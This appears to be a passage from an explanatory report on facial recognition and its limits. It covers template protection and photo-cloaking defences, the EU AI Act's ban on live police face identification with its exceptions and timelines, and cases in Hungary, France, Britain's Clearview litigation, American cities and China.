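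*SlerpFace* uses a stronger transformation to defend against diffusion models. It rotates templates towards random noise, so that a diffusion model given one no longer generates the same person's face. It rotates probe and gallery templates the same way, so correct and incorrect matches can still be told apart. Such designs need testing by people trying to break them. Another 2024 paper, *Breaking Template Protection*, was about reconstructing faces from protected templates.

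Cancelling a template also can't undo what a thief has already done with it. A thief who has the old key can still learn as much from the stolen copy as before.

### How much noise a search can take

Adding random noise to each stored template, as Fu and colleagues do in their system for recognising people by their whole body, needs no key that somebody might steal. The loss of accuracy follows from the geometry. Suppose a template has 512 numbers and length one, and the operator adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each number. On average, every similarity score is then multiplied by about

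```
1 ÷ √(1 + 512 × σ²)
```

The table applies this to a correct match that would have scored 0.60 without noise.

| Noise per number (σ) | Similarity of the noisy template to the original | Average score of the correct match |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 0.04 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Scores between strangers stay close to zero, so a small amount of noise does little damage if the police lower the threshold accordingly. With more noise, the scores of correct matches fall towards those of lookalikes, and the police must either miss people they are looking for or stop more strangers.

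Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much anyone can learn from the noisy version of a template. A smaller value of its parameter, ε, gives stronger protection. Under the standard formula, with ε = 1 and a 1 in 100,000 allowance for failure, hiding a whole template would require noise with a σ of about 9.7. That noise would be more than 200 times as long as the template, which would make the search useless. A working face search can therefore only blur a template, which gives a far weaker guarantee.

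Repeated sightings weaken the protection from noise further. If a camera films a commuter 100 times and stores each template with fresh noise, a thief who averages them reduces the noise tenfold. At σ = 0.10, the average would have a similarity to the true template of about 0.98 instead of 0.40. Fu and colleagues allow for this by tracking how much repeated queries reveal, but that works only while the operator enforces the limit. Their design also assumes an adversary who runs the search as intended and is only curious about the data.

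### Altering photographs and covering the face

People can also try to keep their faces out of these systems. Fawkes, a program that Shawn Shan and colleagues at the University of Chicago released in 2020, makes tiny changes to photographs before people post them online. A face recognition program trained on the altered pictures then fails to recognise the person in a normal one. In the researchers' tests, Fawkes worked more than 95 per cent of the time, and every time against the commercial services they tried.

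The advantage didn't last. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Evani Radiya-Dixit and colleagues showed that the people running face search can wait for a better program, or train one on altered pictures, and then run it on photographs collected years before. The owner can't change pictures that others have already copied. Altering holiday photographs also doesn't affect a police gallery, which holds pictures from arrests or driving licences.

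Covering the face works better, but less well than it used to. In July 2020 NIST tested 89 programs on one-to-one checks, using photographs with masks drawn on. The best missed about 5 per cent of masked people, compared with 0.3 per cent without masks, and many otherwise good programs missed between 20 and 50 per cent. By December that year, after suppliers had adapted to the pandemic, the best new programs missed between 2.4 and 5 per cent. The tests used good photographs, so a masked person on a street at night is more likely to be missed than these figures suggest, particularly with sunglasses or a hat.

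A mask doesn't hide a person's build or clothes from programs that match whole bodies, and the wearer's phone can still reveal their location. Masks may also be illegal where people most want to wear them. Hong Kong banned face coverings at public gatherings during the 2019 protests, and its highest court upheld the ban the following year.

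## The European Union's ban on live face identification and its exceptions

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. The European Parliament backed a full ban in June 2023 but gave way in the final negotiations that December, according to Biometric Update.

### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 bans "real-time" remote biometric identification by police in publicly accessible spaces. Biometric identification means working out who someone is by comparing their body or behaviour with stored records, so the ban covers gait as well as faces. It does not cover a phone that checks its owner's face. "Remote" means the person plays no active part, usually because the camera is some way off. A publicly accessible space is anywhere the public can go, even if they need a ticket, such as a street,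 station, shop or stadium.

The ban applies to police and to anyone acting for them. A shop that scans customers' faces for its own purposes, such as spotting known shoplifters, must instead comply with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The Act also does not cover systems that a state uses only for national security or defence.

*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use in which police put face recognition cameras in a shopping mall to find wanted people. London's police do much the same from vans.

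Police may still use live facial recognition when it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The first is to find missing people or particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. The second is to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. The third is to find a suspect in one of 16 kinds of crime, if the crime carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned, according to the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The 16 include murder, rape, armed robbery, drug trafficking and environmental crime, but not burglary, fraud or rioting.

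Police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing it. That law may be stricter than the Act, and in a state without one the ban is complete. If police in a country with such a law want to use live face identification to find an abducted girl, they must first assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A judge, or an independent authority whose decisions bind the police, must then approve this particular search, with limits on its place, duration and targets.

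In an emergency, police may start using live face identification before they have approval. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 35* limits this exception to cases where getting approval first is effectively impossible. Police must then request it within 24 hours, and if the judge refuses, they must stop and delete everything. They must also report each use to the data protection regulator, and may not take action that harms somebody based on a match alone.

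London's practice would fail several of these tests. The Met use nearly the same long watchlist everywhere, but the Act requires police to name their targets for each use. The Met would also have to remove people who missed a court date over a theft.

### Looser rules for recorded footage, and a later start

The Act classifies retrospective search as "high-risk", so police may use it under conditions. To search for a person suspected or convicted of a crime, they must request approval from a judge, or another authority whose decisions are binding, within 48 hours of starting. They need no approval to identify an unknown suspect for the first time. Every search must be linked to a crime, the threat of a crime or a missing person.

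The Act also requires two people to check each match separately, though a country may drop this for its police.

None of these rules for retrospective search applies yet. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a delay in November 2025, saying the technical standards were not ready. The delay became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules had been due to start six days later. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

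| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Bans on live identification and on untargeted scraping of faces | 2 February 2025 |
| Fines for breaking the bans | 2 August 2025 |
| Rules for retrospective search | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) |
| Same rules, for systems that public authorities already have by then | 2 August 2030 |

Fines for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies. Until the new rules start, police who search recorded footage must still obey a 2016 EU directive that lets them process biometric data only when strictly necessary. The directive sets no deadline for a judge's approval.

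### Where "real-time" ends

The live ban applies now and the retrospective rules do not, so it matters a great deal whether a search counts as live. Under the Act, a search is real-time if the capture, comparison and identification happen "without a significant delay". This includes searches with short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a few seconds. In guidelines of 4 February 2025, the Commission wrote that what counts as significant depends on the case, but that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera filmed them.

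This works well for a shop or a station, but less well for a march. Suppose an officer photographs a marcher at three o'clock and gets a name at ten past. The marcher has left that street corner but is still in the march, and the guidelines don't settle whether "the place" is the corner or the march. If the officer sends the same photograph at nine in the evening, the search is plainly retrospective, even though the program, the gallery and the marcher are the same. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation.

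### Hungary's ban on Pride marches

Changes to Hungarian law soon tested the definition. On 18 March 2025 Hungary's parliament, then controlled by Viktor Orbán's party, amended three laws within 24 hours and without public debate. The first change let police ban assemblies such as Budapest Pride, the city's annual LGBTQ march. Under the second, anyone who attended a banned march risked a fine of 200,000 forints, about €500. The second and third together allowed face search for every petty offence, including jaywalking, when previously it was allowed only for those that could lead to detention.

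EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a joint analysis by four civil liberties groups, explains how the search works. It compares a face with a national register of templates that the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences computes from the photographs on identity cards, passports and driving licences, so the register must cover most adults. In a criminal case, police send a picture to the institute, and two experts must independently agree on a match. For a petty offence, police connect to the institute's system directly, receive the five closest faces and choose one themselves, so people suspected of the least serious offences get the weakest check. If the system sets no minimum similarity score, a search for a visitor from Vienna who joined the march would still return five Hungarians.

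The four groups argue that this is live identification because police at a march can send a picture and get a name while the person is still walking, and nothing in the Hungarian law makes them wait. The counterargument is that the system handles one still picture at a time, an officer has to choose whom to look up, and the Act treats footage that existed before the search as retrospective material. A Commission spokesperson told Zsiros (2025), in *Hungary's Gay Pride surveillance would breach the EU's AI Act*, that the answer depended on when the police ran the software. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament who had steered the Act through it, called the plan illegal.

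The four groups are right that the Hungarian law permits live face identification, but that does not show that police used it. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, one of the groups, reports that people saw facial recognition vans at the 2025 marches in Budapest and Pécs. These sightings do not establish whether the equipment was running or how quickly it returned names.

A second legal difficulty was that the Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so Hungary could argue that the ban does not cover petty offences. EDRi replies that European courts consider an offence's nature and penalty as well as its label. Organising a banned march was also a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the same cameras would film organisers and marchers. This reply is persuasive, because if the ban did not cover petty offences, somebody suspected of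 jaywalking would have less protection from live face search than somebody suspected of murder.

If the searches were retrospective, the Act did not restrict them in 2025. The spokesperson had expected the rules on retrospective search to take effect that August, a few weeks after the Budapest march, but they will now take effect almost two and a half years after it.

A record 200,000 to 300,000 people marched in Budapest despite the threat of face search. It is unclear from the turnout how many people the threat kept at home, because the ban on the march brought out many who might not otherwise have come.

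In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled against the child protection provision on which Hungary's Pride ban rested, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026). Orbán's government had lost power by May, and the new interior minister said that Pride "must be made possible", though Brussels Signal's *Hungary new government backs Budapest pride* (2026) reported that the government would not repeal the restrictions at once. *Hungarian lawmakers approve bill to remove anti-LGBTQ provisions from ‘child protection’ law* (Lavers, 2026) reports that parliament voted in October to remove those provisions. Their repeal does not end face search for petty offences, which rests on separate legislation.

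### France's 80,000 cameras

In October 2026, protests over the cost of living in France turned into rioting and looting. Police investigators in Paris could draw on 80,000 security cameras, including those on public transport, according to The Korea Times' *How are French police identifying looters?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report. The work it describes was much slower than a computer search for faces. About a dozen specialists started from posts on TikTok, Instagram and other platforms, then looked through camera footage for the same crimes. One officer followed four youths from camera to camera, almost to their homes, by watching the screen.

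The French justice minister, Gérald Darmanin, announced that face search would be used to compare police mugshots with pictures on social media. Article 5 does not prohibit this, because its ban on face identification covers only live use and these pictures were posted earlier. Nor does it prohibit officers from identifying people by watching videos, because an officer is not a biometric system. The rules due in 2027 would hardly change this, because police would need no approval for the initial identification of an unknown looter.

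The Agence France-Presse report concerns looters, whereas *Pourquoi nous sommes contre la reconnaissance faciale* (2026), by the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, describes the announcement as a plan to identify participants in the protest movement. The difference matters because a search for everyone who marched, unlike a search for looters, has no link to a crime. The European Court of Human Rights had already ruled against Russia over its treatment of a peaceful protester in the Glukhin case.

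France restricts live face recognition. CaraComp's *Facial Recognition CCTV Ban* (2026) reports that the country has extended limits on face recognition in "algorithmic" cameras, which analyse what happens in a scene, to the end of 2030. Mushro's *France's Protests Reveal Europe's Expanding Surveillance of Dissent* (2026) objects that these cameras scan crowds for potential "violent events". The ban on live identification does not cover software that flags a fight without identifying anyone, but mistakes by such software could also send police to the wrong people.

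The ban may not cover face searches on police phones. La Brèche's *Les forces de l’ordre « utilisent illégalement un outil de reconnaissance faciale »* (2026) reports that in Marseille in April 2025, officers photographed an 18-year-old apprentice pastry cook named Ahmed during a street check and learned his immigration status without asking for papers. Ariane Lavrilleux, a journalist at the investigative site Disclose, told the paper that police were using the tool illegally. The identification was certainly real-time, because it took place while he stood there. It is less obvious that it was remote, since he was facing the phone and knew about it. If a court decided that it was not remote, officers could keep identifying people one at a time without breaking the ban on live identification.

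### Clearview AI and the unpaid fines

Article 5 also bans AI systems that build or expand face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. The ban does not stop investigators from gathering pictures of one suspect, but it could apply to a city that added every passer-by's face to a searchable database. The wording is less clear about a police force that only searches a database someone else built.

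Clearview AI, the best-known company of this kind, lets police pay to search photographs it has scraped. European regulators acted against it under the GDPR and its British equivalent before the AI Act applied.

| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for failing to comply |
| Britain | 2022 | more than £7.5 million |
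| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU fines against Clearview total €95.7 million, and the company has not paid them. It has no office in the EU, says it has no customers there, and argues that the GDPR does not apply to it. Regulators therefore have nothing to seize, and no treaty obliges American courts to collect the fines. The Dutch regulator said it would examine whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible. In 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint, which might affect managers who want to travel in Europe.

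Regulators have had more success against Clearview's customers than against the company itself. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview. Such fines can keep a company out of the European market, but they do not remove Europeans from its database.

The British case has lasted longest. The ICO, the data regulator, fined Clearview in 2022 and served it an enforcement notice. A tribunal decided in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal partly reversed that decision in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, sets out the three disputed points, relying on the submission of Privacy International, a campaign group that supports the regulator.

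British data law applies to a foreign company if it monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, so the judges must decide whether Clearview does. If it does not, they must decide whether its work is closely enough related to its customers' monitoring. Even if it is, Clearview argues that the law does not apply, because its customers are foreign states whose policing the law does not cover. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and says that an order to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

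Privacy International responds that immunity belongs to states and does not extend to private contractors. If Clearview's argument succeeded, any company abroad could collect the faces of British residents without answering to the regulator, as long as it sold searches only to foreign police. If Clearview loses, the regulator will have established its power but will still have to collect the money from a company in the United States. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

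### American city bans and Chinese rules

In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large American city to ban its police and other departments from using face recognition. Later that year it had to amend the ordinance, because the ban also covered the phones that city employees unlocked with their faces. Boston and Portland, Oregon, adopted bans in 2020, and Portland's also covered private businesses in places open to the public.

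Police have found these bans easy to get round. The Washington Post found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also had a ban, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. A city can bind only its own employees, and a search that another force runs as a favour may leave no record in the city that asked.

Other places replaced their bans with conditions, as New Orleans did in 2022. Virginia had in effect stopped local police from using the technology in 2021, but a year later it allowed them to use approved programs for listed purposes. A program must find at least 98 per cent of the right people in a relevant NIST test and perform similarly across demographic groups. The 98 per cent requirement covers only missed matches, so a program could meet it and still often return the wrong people.

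China's rules on face recognition took effect on 1 June 2025. Companies and other organisations must have a specific purpose and a real need for it, generally obtain separate consent, and offer another way to prove identity if that would serve the same purpose. Anyone who stores the faces of 100,000 people must register with the authorities. Cameras may not recognise faces in hotel rooms, changing rooms or toilets. In public places, face recognition equipment must be necessary for public security and have a clear sign.

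China's rules protect people against a landlord or a gym, but they do little to restrain the police, since they accept public security as a reason for the cameras and contain no list of crimes like the one in the AI Act. They mostly restrict private businesses such as shops, whereas the European law may limit shops less strictly than the police.

### A full ban or regulated use

La Quadrature du Net wants the technology banned outright and rejects better rules or better programs as a solution. The argument for a ban is that any exception requires a working system. To look for an abducted girl within minutes, police need the cameras, the program and trained staff in place before she disappears. After that, only a rule stops them from searching for demonstrators, and Hungary's parliament changed such a rule in a day. Kilian Vieth-Ditlmann of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on automated decisions,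 argues that none of the historic protests of recent decades would have happened under such surveillance. The record march in Budapest shows that this goes too far, but it is still a loss if fewer people are willing to take risks at a protest that does go ahead.

Supporters of regulated use can answer that a parliament able to widen an exception in a day can also repeal a ban in a day. A ban also harms some people, such as missing people whom police do not find in time, and it may move searches to places where they are not logged, as in San Francisco and Austin. Supporters also need not defend every current use. The Hungarian groups that HVG reports on asked parliament to restore the earlier law on face search, and then to hold a public debate on how serious an offence must be to justify a search.

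The campaigners' best response is that repealing a ban changes only the law. If a city has no face-matching cameras, the government must still buy and install them, which takes time and attracts attention. This argument is good against live systems but weak against retrospective search, which needs little more than a photograph, a gallery and a computer. Hungary had kept its register of faces for about ten years before it used face search on marchers.

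Regulation can fail when oversight exists only on paper, as it did in Buenos Aires. The AI Act partly avoids this problem by requiring a judge's approval before a live search, so if the judge does not act, the police normally cannot start one.

The Act is strictest about live search because officers act on a match at once, with little time to check it, and because cameras that identify people as they pass can make everyone feel watched. But tracing a known person through recorded footage also scans the whole crowd. From December 2027, police will need approval to trace a known suspect this way, but they can seek it for any crime and up to 48 hours after they begin. They will be able to trace a shoplifter through a week of a city's recordings, although the Act bans searching for the same person live.
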